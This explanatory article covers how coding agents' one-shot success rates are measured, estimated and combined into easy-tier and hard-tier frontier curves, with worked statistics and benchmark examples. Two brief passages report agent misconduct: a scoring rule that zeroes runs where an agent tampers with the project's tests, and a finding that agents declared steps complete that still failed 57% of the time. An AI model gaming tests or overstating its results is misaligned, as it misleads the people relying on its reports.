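# One-shot success rates on easy and hard coding tasks as a measure of the coding-agent frontier

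## What is measured: agents, tasks, attempts and success

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. A person gives it a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and the agent works on the project by itself until it submits a change or stops. Its one-shot success rate is the share of tasks it completes in a single attempt with no human correction. Researchers and AI companies use these rates to track how much software work agents can do unaided and how that changes from one model to the next.

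Agents of this kind are recent. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Claude developer Anthropic on its own engineering, describes staff copying short pieces of code from chatbots by hand in 2023–2025. Agents that edited whole files followed in 2025, and by mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. A few test cases are enough to judge a short piece of code, but an evaluator testing an agent has to supply a working project and a way to decide whether the agent did the job.

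### The agent and its scaffold

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold (many authors write "harness" or "framework"), turns that text into action. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the request and a record of the work so far. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the output to the record.

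*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds. Their main parts are the control loop, the tools the model can call, the handling of stored state, and a strategy for context, meaning what to shorten or drop when the record is longer than the model can take in. Seven rely mainly on the simple loop described above. Others follow a fixed sequence of stages or search through a tree of candidate fixes. The scaffolds have between 0 and 37 tools, but every one that lets the model act on its own provides some way to read, search, edit and run code.

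A success rate therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's engineers point out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether agents can keep building on their own earlier code. Its models ran in one of four scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A gap between two models in such a test may come partly from their scaffolds.

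### One task from prompt to verdict

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks on which evaluators count successes. Each task has instructions, an environment (the files, installed software and limits on what the agent may access) and a scorer, the procedure that decides whether an attempt passes or fails.

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has 500 tasks, each a real bug from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The task django-15863 comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and involves floatformat, a filter that rounds numbers for display. Zíma showed in a Django bug ticket, *Filter floatformat drops precision in decimal numbers*, that the filter corrupted long decimals. When set to 20 decimal places, it printed 42.12345678901234567890 as 42.12345678901234400000, because the code converted exact decimal numbers into floating-point numbers, which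 hold only about 16 significant digits.

An agent attempting the task receives the issue description and a copy of the code with the bug still in it. It does not see the tests that will determine whether its attempt succeeds. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two attempts at this task, both in a scaffold called SWE-agent. One used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and took 37 actions. It browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, ran several rounds of checks and submitted. The other used OpenAI's much older GPT-4 and took 36 actions. It found the right file, then edited the code repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

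The scorer then ran Django's test suite on each result. On SWE-bench Verified, a solution passes only if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Claude 4 Sonnet's attempt passed, while GPT-4's failed and got no credit for finding the right file. An agent's closing message does not count either. Anthropic separates the transcript, which may end with the agent saying it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

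A pass means that the tests succeeded, which doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. Django's maintainers accepted a human repair for this same bug, but in *floatformat() crashes on "0.0000"*, Issaris later traced a new crash to that repair. For some zero values, the code computed a precision of zero digits, which Python's decimal arithmetic does not allow. Evidently no test covered this case, so an agent that submitted the identical repair would have passed.

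Scoring methods also differ. Some tasks produce a number, such as how much faster a program runs, and the evaluator has to choose a threshold for success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets its thresholds to represent human performance on the same task. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents repair web applications, a second AI agent opens the repaired application in a browser and checks its behaviour. Work inside Anthropic usually has no hidden test suite, so a Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

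### Three meanings of "one-shot"

Here, "one-shot" means one attempt without human correction, though the attempt can be long. *ISO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on speeding up the software that serves language models, allowed agents 120 minutes per task, during which they could run tests, measure performance and refine their code. This counts as one shot because no person stepped in. Claude 4 Sonnet's 37 actions on the Django bug also count as one shot.

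Other authors use "one-shot" for a single generation, in which the model writes its answer once, without tools or any chance to run its code. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "one-shot generation" in this sense with sustained autonomous work. A model that is poor at one-shot generation may still do well in one attempt as an agent, since it can run its faulty first draft, read the error message and revise the code.

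In its oldest usage, "one-shot" describes the prompt. A one-shot prompt includes one worked example, such as a bug report with its fix, before the real request, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. The number of examples is unrelated to how many attempts the model gets.

Some test designs are borderline cases of the first meaning. In SWE-AGI's 22 tasks, agents build whole programs, such as parsers and interpreters, from published standards. The agent sees a tenth of the tests while it works and the rest stay hidden, but it may submit, learn whether it passed, and submit again. No human corrects it, but this feedback makes success easier than under a rule of one final submission.

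An evaluator can run the same task several times and still measure one-shot success, provided that each run starts afresh and the evaluator averages the results. The average estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Multi-step SWE* used four runs per task, and Kwa and colleagues used about eight. Pass@k is a more generous measure that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

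### Four ways to rate difficulty

The simplest difficulty rating is a label assigned by the task's author. Zhang and colleagues sorted their tasks into 6 easy, 8 medium and 8 hard, mainly by how much code they expected a solution to need, with some allowance for complications such as strict rules on recovering from errors. Such labels can be assigned before any agent runs, so that the agents' scores cannot influence them, but they depend on the authors' guess about what will be difficult.

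The difficulty of a task can be measured by how long it takes a human to complete. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at the AI evaluation organisation METR, timed skilled professionals on each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that a few very slow people would not dominate the average. Their shortest example, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes 3 seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs on graphics chips takes 8 hours. They use these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds with a given probability.

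How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to resolve issues in its own code. Many published times are also estimates. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators judged how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the project.

Completion time also leaves out expertise. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan raised this with Rein, a METR researcher, by comparing two exercises. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but the equation seems harder, and fewer people can solve it. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. He said models already answer questions that very few people can but still fail at much more ordinary jobs, and he thinks the length of a task comes closer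 to capturing what they lack.

Evaluators can also rate a task's difficulty by how often earlier models solved it. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) did this in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* for 45,769 tasks, with an average of 4.8 runs per task, all by one model in one scaffold. They could predict much of this difficulty without running an agent, mainly from how scattered the required edits were and how large the project was. The rating reflects obstacles that no human annotator noticed, but it could not rank tasks within the 49.8% where every run succeeded or the 32.5% where every run failed. It also depends on which models were run. A task that no run solves may be broken rather than hard, which Anthropic says is most often the case when a leading model fails all of many attempts.

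The last approach is to grade tasks by how open-ended the request is. Anthropic illustrates the range with the work its employees receive as they gain experience. A newcomer might be told to fix a broken export button. Someone more experienced has to investigate why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior employees have to decide what the team should build next quarter. In its records of agent sessions, the company classifies tasks as trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended, where open-ended means that the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A small repair can also be harder when the request is less specific. The prompt in *SWEeper-Bench* does not name the bug, so the agent has to discover, for example, that a board one user shares never appears in the recipient's sidebar.

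These ratings can put the same two tasks in opposite orders. SWE-AGI includes jq, a language for querying data files, and pug, a language for writing web page templates. The authors labelled jq hard and pug medium. Yet all four of the leading agents they tested passed jq, and only two passed pug. By label jq is the harder task, and by pass rate pug is. The label went mainly by expected code volume, and three of the four agents did write more code for jq, so the authors' estimate of size was reasonable. Size just wasn't what defeated the agents. (With a single reported result per agent and task, chance could account for some of this.)

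The time a task takes a human can be an equally poor guide to its pass rate. Annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated that the task matplotlib-23476 would take under 15 minutes, and the reference fix is three lines long, but none of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied solved it. On high-resolution screens, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution, and the value doubled again each time a user saved and reloaded the figure. The reference fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent identified the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files in the code that draws to the screen.

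### The frontier

The frontier at a given date is the best score any eligible model has reached by then on a fixed set of tasks under fixed conditions. A new model changes it only by scoring higher.

A single frontier for all tasks doesn't show what kind of work the agents can do. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. An agent that passes every easy task and no hard one scores 50%, and so does an agent that passes 40 easy and 10 hard. The first would be the better choice for small bug fixes, but the second would be better to try on a difficult redesign. The combined curve also depends on the mix of tasks, since adding easy ones raises it even if the agents haven't changed. Separate curves for easy and hard tasks avoid both problems, as long as each task keeps its label. If an evaluator redefined the hard tasks after every release as those the newest models failed, the hard curve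 would stay low however much the agents improved.

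## What a one-shot success probability says and leaves out

The same coding agent can pass a task on one run and fail the same task on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on a request to let programmers loop directly over Django's Paginator, which splits long lists into pages. The model's first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were the same in both runs. In one run it then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class", looked in a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the other it wrote "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

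Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. In theory, the model then always picks the most likely token and produces the same output each time. The output can still vary because hardware rounding and the way a server groups requests slightly change the calculations, and one changed token affects everything the model writes afterwards.

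So an agent has a probability of success on each task. Let p(i,j) be the chance that agent j solves task i in one run. On a benchmark of N tasks, the agent's one-shot success rate is the average of these chances:

S(j) = [p(1,j) + p(2,j) + … + p(N,j)] / N

Many authors call the one-shot success probability pass@1. An evaluator can only estimate it, because a single run produces just a pass or a fail. The probability also depends on the scorer. If a faulty test rejects every solution, p(i,j) is zero for every agent.

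### Two agents that both score 50%

Suppose agent A always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while agent B solves every task half the time. Their one-shot success rates are equal, but their results over four attempts are very different.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of four succeeds (pass@4) | 50% | 93.75% |
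| All four succeed | 50% | 6.25% |

B's chance of failing a task four times in a row is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so it has a 93.75% chance of solving the task at least once in four attempts. Its chance of succeeding all four times is also 6.25%. Extra attempts make no difference for A.

Someone who works with A can learn which tasks to give it and rely on the results. With B, they have to check every result, but another try or two will usually fix a failure.

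If a task has success probability p and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k and the probability that all k runs succeed is p^k. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average of these values over its tasks. Putting the benchmark's overall success rate into the formulas gives the wrong answer for most agents, because it assumes that the agent has the same success probability on every task, as B does.

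### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

In 2019 Kulal and colleagues measured pass@k by generating exactly k programs for each problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that results obtained this way can vary a lot from one experiment to the next. They were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short Python problems. They generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

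pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent passes a task in 3 of 5 runs and the evaluator wants pass@2. Five runs make ten possible pairs, and only one consists of two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 1/10 = 90%. The matching formula for the probability that all k runs succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Three of the ten pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate is 30%.

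Chen and colleagues show that using the observed 60% to estimate the chance of at least one success in two runs, as 1 − 0.4² = 84%, gives a result that is too low on average. The formula in effect allows the same failed run to count twice.

All-k success comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in jobs such as customer service, and many authors write it as pass^k. Both formulas assume that the runs are interchangeable. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this assumption holds when earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. It would fail if, for example, the first run altered a database that the second run used.

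Success probabilities can differ enormously within one benchmark. Codex had a 0.9 chance of writing a function that adds one to every number in a list. Its chance was 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple code that rotates letters in groups of three. With 100 tries, a 0.005 chance per try becomes a 39% chance of at least one success. Over the whole set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each and 70.2% with 100. (These were single generations without tools, so the 28.8% is not an agent's success rate.)

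### What repeated runs of agents show

Real agents fall between A and B. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran each agent three times on 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. The agent answers questions about a codebase in 124 tasks, writes missing tests in 90, and reorganises code without changing its behaviour in 70. A language model checks each attempt against requirements that software engineers wrote, and an attempt fails if it misses any mandatory requirement. The test-writing and reorganising tasks also have automatic checks.

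OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in Codex CLI, passed 43.5% of its attempts and 29.2% of the tasks all three times. If it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, the all-three figure would also be 43.5%. If it had the same chance on every task, the figure would be about 8%. Its successes were therefore fairly concentrated in particular tasks, but on many tasks the result varied between attempts.

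Two other agents in the study closely resemble the hypothetical A and B. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, passed 31.8% of attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code passed 31.6%. But Opus 4.6 passed 21.1% of the tasks on all three attempts, while Sonnet 4.6 passed only 14.4% that consistently.

Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, summarises the results for Scale AI, the company that built the benchmark. He writes that models are two to three times more likely to succeed "on one attempt" than on all three. In the paper, that ratio compares succeeding at least once in three attempts with succeeding all three times. The drop from the one-shot rate to the all-three rate is smaller, at 30–50% for the best agents.

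Each of the 69 tasks in the *Multi-step SWE* benchmark is a series of 5 to 15 requests, or steps, in which the agent keeps building on its own code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it from Lua 5.1 to Lua 5.5. The agent has a budget of two to four hours for each request. A run solves the task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved the whole task in only 18.5% of its runs.

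With four runs on each of 69 tasks, every model had 276 runs. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Successful runs (of 276) | One-shot rate | Tasks solved at least once (of 69) | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 18.5% | 22 | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 17.8% | 17 | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28 | 10.1% | 19 | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28 | 10.1% | 15 | 21.7% |

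Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. If it had had an 18.5% chance on every task, it would have solved about 56%, but many of its successes were repeats on the same tasks. The ranking also changes with the number of attempts. Fable 5.1 had far more successful runs than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it solved only 17 different tasks, while Gemini's 28 successful runs covered 19. Gemini's two-task lead could be luck. The difference in spread is harder to attribute to luck, since Fable 5.1 solved its 17 tasks in almost three of four runs on average, and Gemini 4 Argon solved its 19 in about one and a half.

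Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven models five runs each on 100 tasks. Engineers wrote the tasks for projects they knew well, and the final set favours tasks that leading models found difficult. Runs can earn partial credit: a typical task has about ten weighted criteria, and a run earns the total weight of those it meets. Missing an essential criterion caps the score, and on some tasks breaking a basic rule, such as tampering with the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. Opus 5.5's headline score of 67.3% is therefore its average credit, and it earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs.

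One model had no valid run on one task, which leaves 699 model-task pairs. Only 26 pairs earned full credit on all five runs, and only 14 earned zero on all five. The rest fall in neither group mostly because of partial credit rather than chance. For example, an agent that does 60% of a job on every run earns neither full credit nor zero. If only full credit counts as success, the totals for each model show that 564 pairs never succeeded, 109 succeeded on some runs, and 26 succeeded on all of them.

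### When a task looks impossible

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, recorded eight attempts at each of 128 tasks by an agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough to run on a single desktop graphics card. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 on some runs but not others.

*AgentLens* (2026) reports a more even split. GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, ran 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on 16. *AgentLens* used this model because it was good enough to complete many scenarios but unsteady enough to expose variation. The share of tasks with mixed results depends on how hard the tasks are for the agent, since tasks far beyond or far within its ability tend to come out the same way on every run.

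An agent may be able to solve a task even if it has failed every attempt so far. If it solves the task one time in ten, the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and it would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Even an agent that solves a task 31% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing eight times in a row.

Two modified versions of Nguyen's agent, run alongside the original, made 664 attempts at the 83 tasks that the original never solved. They succeeded 10 times, on 7 different tasks. Nguyen does not credit the modifications with making these tasks solvable, because one would expect a few successes on tasks with a low but non-zero chance of being solved. When a new model solves a supposedly impossible task, the earlier model may likewise have had a small chance of solving it all along.

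### Error from the tasks and error from the runs

A measured success rate depends on which tasks the evaluator happened to include and on how the runs happened to go. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and separates them with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance. For N tasks with n runs each, it gives

variance of the score = (V_tasks + V_runs / n) / N

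V_tasks is the variance of p(i,j) across tasks. V_runs is the average of p(i,j) × (1 − p(i,j)), a product that is largest when p(i,j) is 0.5 and zero when p(i,j) is 0 or 1.

Agents A and B are the two extremes. Every probability for A is 0 or 1, so V_runs is zero and V_tasks is 0.25. On 100 tasks, the standard error of A's score (the typical size of the error) is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. Rerunning A on the same tasks would give the same score each time, but a different set of 100 tasks might contain 45 or 55 that it can solve. B also has a standard error of 5 points with one run per task, but all of it comes from the runs, so four runs per task would halve it.

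For the models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested, the choice of tasks caused more uncertainty than variation between runs. The 95% margins of error were ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks and ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for variation between runs. More tasks would have reduced both kinds of error, while more runs would have helped little.

Error from the choice of tasks matters when a score is meant to apply beyond those tasks. It doesn't matter in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions, because a learner needs to know only the answers to those questions. A coding benchmark is usually meant to represent a much larger body of work, so its score should be reported with both kinds of error.

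Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of the error from the choice of tasks, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 ± 4.3, so their ranges overlap. But when the scores are compared task by task, Fable 5.1 led by an average of 6.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Wang calculates the gap needed for a significant difference between two models scoring near 50% on the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues used. The gap must be about 11 points if the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated. Comparing the scores problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to 2–4 points.

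Wang finds that once the evaluator has matched the tasks, most of the remaining error usually comes from variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified with 60,000 attempts at single tasks, covering three open-weight models in two scaffolds at different temperatures. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, and the gap between its best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, with typical variation, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A record that beats the old one by 2 points on a single run may therefore be luck, especially if it is the highest of many scores.

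Reporting easy and hard tasks separately makes each success rate less precise, because each is based on fewer tasks. With 50 tasks in a tier and one run per task, the standard error is about 7 points for a success rate of 50% and about 3 points for a rate of 95%. SWE-AGI has six easy tasks, so the result on one task changes its easy-task rate by about 17 points.

### Choosing the right measure

The one-shot rate is the right number when nobody will check the result before it takes effect, since only the first attempt counts. It also matters when checking is expensive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per success as total cost, including failed attempts and human review time, divided by the number of successes. On the question-answering and test-writing tasks of SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 cost about $1.90 per attempt and passed about 40%, or $4.75 per success. If an engineer also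 spent $50 worth of time reviewing each attempt, the cost would be about $130 per success. Halving the model's price would then save less than $3 per success, while doubling its one-shot rate would save about $65.

Pass@k suits work with a reliable check that is easy to run, such as a thorough test suite. As Chen and colleagues point out, it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single program. Selecting the best of 100 programs raised the figure to 77.5% when the selection used the tests, but only to 44.5% when it used the model's own confidence. An agent's report on its own work is also a weak check. In *Multi-step SWE*, steps that agents declared complete without mentioning any shortcomings still failed 57% of the time.

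All-k success matters when an agent does the same job repeatedly and each failure causes harm. *τ-bench* introduced it for such cases, because a customer service agent has to apply the same rules to everyone who makes the same request. A programmer might likewise have an agent update a project's dependencies every night. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time and the nights are independent, its chance of succeeding 30 nights in a row is only 21%.

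In five runs per task on ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Opus 5.5 for users who can make several attempts and verify them, and GPT-6 Astra for those who need a single attempt to be right. The advice on single attempts holds only for some users, because on a task picked at random from the benchmark, one attempt by Opus 5.5 was slightly more likely to earn full credit (26.6% against 23.4%). GPT-6 Astra's consistency is more useful to someone who repeatedly gives it similar tasks and has learned which ones it can do.

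## How to draw a frontier from the scores of many models

A frontier curve combines the success rates of many agents, released over months or years, into one line for each difficulty tier. Drawing it takes five steps.

1. Fix the tasks, the tier each task belongs to, and the conditions. The conditions include the scaffold, the limits on time and spending, and the treatment of attempts that crash or that the model refuses.
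2. Run every eligible model on all the tasks and calculate its one-shot success rate in each tier.
3. Put the models in order of release date.
4. In each tier, record the highest rate reached so far, known as the running maximum.
5. Attach an interval to each point to show how much of the score could be luck.

In symbols, if S(j,d) is the success rate of model j in tier d, the frontier at date t is

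F(d,t) = the largest S(j,d) among models released by date t

Evaluators find it hard to keep tasks and conditions fixed for long. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of the index between May and November 2026. In July the company stopped giving partial credit on questions about codebases. That change lowers scores even if the agents stay the same, so a line drawn through the old and new scores would be misleading. When the company adopted corrected tests for another benchmark in November, it regraded the agents' saved output. Regrading keeps old and new scores comparable and costs much less than running the agents again.

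### A worked example

The six models below are invented, as are their scores. Each tier has 100 tasks, and each model attempts every task once.

| Model | Release | Easy score | Easy frontier | Hard score | Hard frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | January 2025 | 42% | 42% | 6% | 6% |
| Birch | May 2025 | 58% | 58% | 11% | 11% |
| Cedar | September 2025 | 71% | 71% | 9% | 11% |
| Dogwood | January 2026 | 69% | 71% | 27% | 27% |
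| Elm | May 2026 | 88% | 88% | 41% | 41% |
| Fir | September 2026 | 85% | 88% | 56% | 56% |

Cedar raises only the easy frontier, leaving the hard one at Birch's score, and Dogwood then raises only the hard one. At the end of the series, the easy frontier is Elm's 88% and the hard frontier is Fir's 56%, so no single model reaches both. Someone who can use only one model has to choose between Elm, which scores 88% on easy tasks and 41% on hard ones, and Fir, which scores 85% on easy tasks and 56% on hard ones.

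On real leaderboards, too, different models lead different tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that six different models led the nine tests in its Intelligence Index, which covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 led one of the two coding tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the other.

With 100 tasks and one run each, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for Elm's 88% and 10 points for Fir's 56%. Elm's 3-point lead over Fir on easy tasks could easily be luck. Fir's 15-point lead on hard tasks is just large enough to be convincing, since the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points if the evaluator treats the two scores as independent.

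An interval around the leader's score doesn't account for the chance that another model is really the best. To include that chance, an evaluator can draw a new random sample from the tasks, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the whole frontier. Doing this a few thousand times shows how widely the curve varies and how often a different model leads. Resampling doesn't correct the upward bias that comes from always picking the highest score.

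### Why the best of many scores is too high

The highest of many scores usually reflects luck as well as ability. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 50% on a tier of 100 tasks, and the errors in their scores are independent. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is 50 + 1.54 × 5, or about 58%. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 10 points and the expected best score is about 65%.

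This bias can also look like progress. If the same ten models came out one after another, the expected best score so far on 100 tasks would be 50% after the first model, 53% after the second, 56% after the fifth and 58% after the tenth. The curve would rise by 8 points even though no model was better than the one before.

Hard tiers are affected most because they tend to be small. Hard tasks are expensive to write and run. The benchmark described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Each model attempts every task five times, with a limit of 20 hours per attempt, so testing one model can take up to 3,400 hours of agent time.

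The best score among many models tends to overstate their true success rate, and the overstatement is proportionally largest when very few attempts succeed. If ten models each have a 4% chance of solving each task in a set of 25, the expected best score is about 11%, almost three times the true rate. For ten models with a true rate of 95% on 100 easy tasks, the expected best score is 98%.

In practice, the models' errors are partly correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the scores. In the 100-task example, if half of the error variance were shared, the bias from picking the best of ten would drop from 7.7 points to 5.4. The bias also shrinks when one model is far ahead, because chance then rarely changes which model ranks first.

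One remedy is to run the apparent leader again and report only the new runs. If the differences in the 25-task example come entirely from lucky runs, the leader's score will fall from 65% to 50% on average. If the new score is below the runner-up's, the runner-up needs a rerun too. Only models that might hold the record need rerunning, so this adds few runs. If the tasks happen to suit the leader, however, it will do well on them again, so detecting that kind of luck requires new tasks.

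An evaluator can also pool information across models and tasks. Suppose a model solves 65% of 25 hard tasks but performs about average on several hundred related ones. It was probably lucky on the 25, and a statistical model that uses all the results will estimate its success rate on hard tasks at below 65%.

### Which models and settings to include

A frontier of public models shows what customers can use. AI companies also have unreleased models, and including them can change the curve's height and slope. These models have no release date, so the evaluator has to use another date, such as the day training finished.

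METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and examined results for released and unreleased models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that pools many benchmarks. They estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this with an estimate of about 1.7 made before the latest internal models were added.

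Including other companies' models made a larger difference, lowering the estimate to 1.4, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

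The evaluator also has to choose between a common scaffold and the best scaffold for each model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in Terminus-2, which offers a command line and no specialised tools. This makes the comparison fairer but may hold back a model whose developer trained it to use other tools. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports results from a benchmark that allows different scaffolds, including developers' own, and uses each model's best-performing reasoning effort. Those scores are closer to what a well-informed customer could get.

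Choosing the best setting for each model means taking a maximum twice, first over settings and then over models. If five settings are equally good and the evaluator reports the highest of their scores on 100 tasks, that score will be up to 6 points too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

Reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model generates while working through a problem, can affect scores more than the choice of model. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum effort, which cost ten times as much. That is a difference of 23 points, while only 3 points separate the top three models at maximum effort. A curve that mixes low-effort scores for older models with maximum-effort scores for newer ones will exaggerate progress.

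### The frontier of score against cost

A cap on cost restricts the frontier to agents that spend no more than a given amount per task. An evaluator can instead plot every agent's score against its cost on a given date. An agent is on the cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other agent scores at least as well for less money or scores higher for the same money.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* plots score against cost and marks the Pareto frontier with a line. The best value is towards the upper left. Each point is one combination of model, scaffold and settings, so the same model can appear several times. The score is the average of three benchmarks with 322 tasks in total: changes to real projects (FrontierCode), work in a command line, and questions about codebases. The agents attempt each task three times. The average isn't a pure success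 rate, because a passing attempt on FrontierCode earns between 70% and 100%.

These four published results from October 2026 on the company's broader Intelligence Index give a sense of how steep such a frontier can be.

| Model and effort | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | $0.98 | 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | $1.27 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | $6.24 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | $10.04 | 58 |

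Moving from the first row to the second adds 20 points and costs 29 cents more per task. The next 2 points cost almost $5 more, and the last point another $3.80. With a cap of $2 per task, the best of these four scores would be 55 instead of 58. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort is not on the frontier because it costs $13.04 per task and scores lower than Opus 5.5.

The cost figures cover payments for the model's input and output at standard prices. They leave out subscriptions, which many programmers use, and the time people spend supervising the agent.

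A frontier with a fixed cost cap can rise because models become cheaper, even when the best score regardless of price stays the same. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026 based on Artificial Analysis data, estimates that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots the cost of reaching each of several fixed capability levels over time.

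A cap probably affects the hard tier more, because hard tasks usually take an agent more steps. A cap on each attempt may cut off work on a hard task while leaving easy ones untouched. An evaluator comparing the tiers should therefore state whether the cap applies to each attempt or to the average over all tasks.

### Gap and lag

The distance between the easy and hard frontiers can be measured vertically or horizontally. The vertical gap is the difference in their success rates on a given date, in percentage points. The horizontal lag is the time from when the easy frontier crosses a chosen level, usually 50%, to when the hard frontier crosses it.

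In the invented example, the gap between the easy and hard frontiers narrowed from 47 points in May 2026 to 32 points in September, but the hard frontier stayed 16 months behind. The easy frontier reached 41% with Alder in January 2025, and the hard frontier reached it with Elm in May 2026. The easy frontier crossed 50% with Birch in May 2025, and the hard frontier crossed it with Fir in September 2026. The gap narrowed because the hard frontier rose while the easy one stayed at 88%, where it had little room left to rise.

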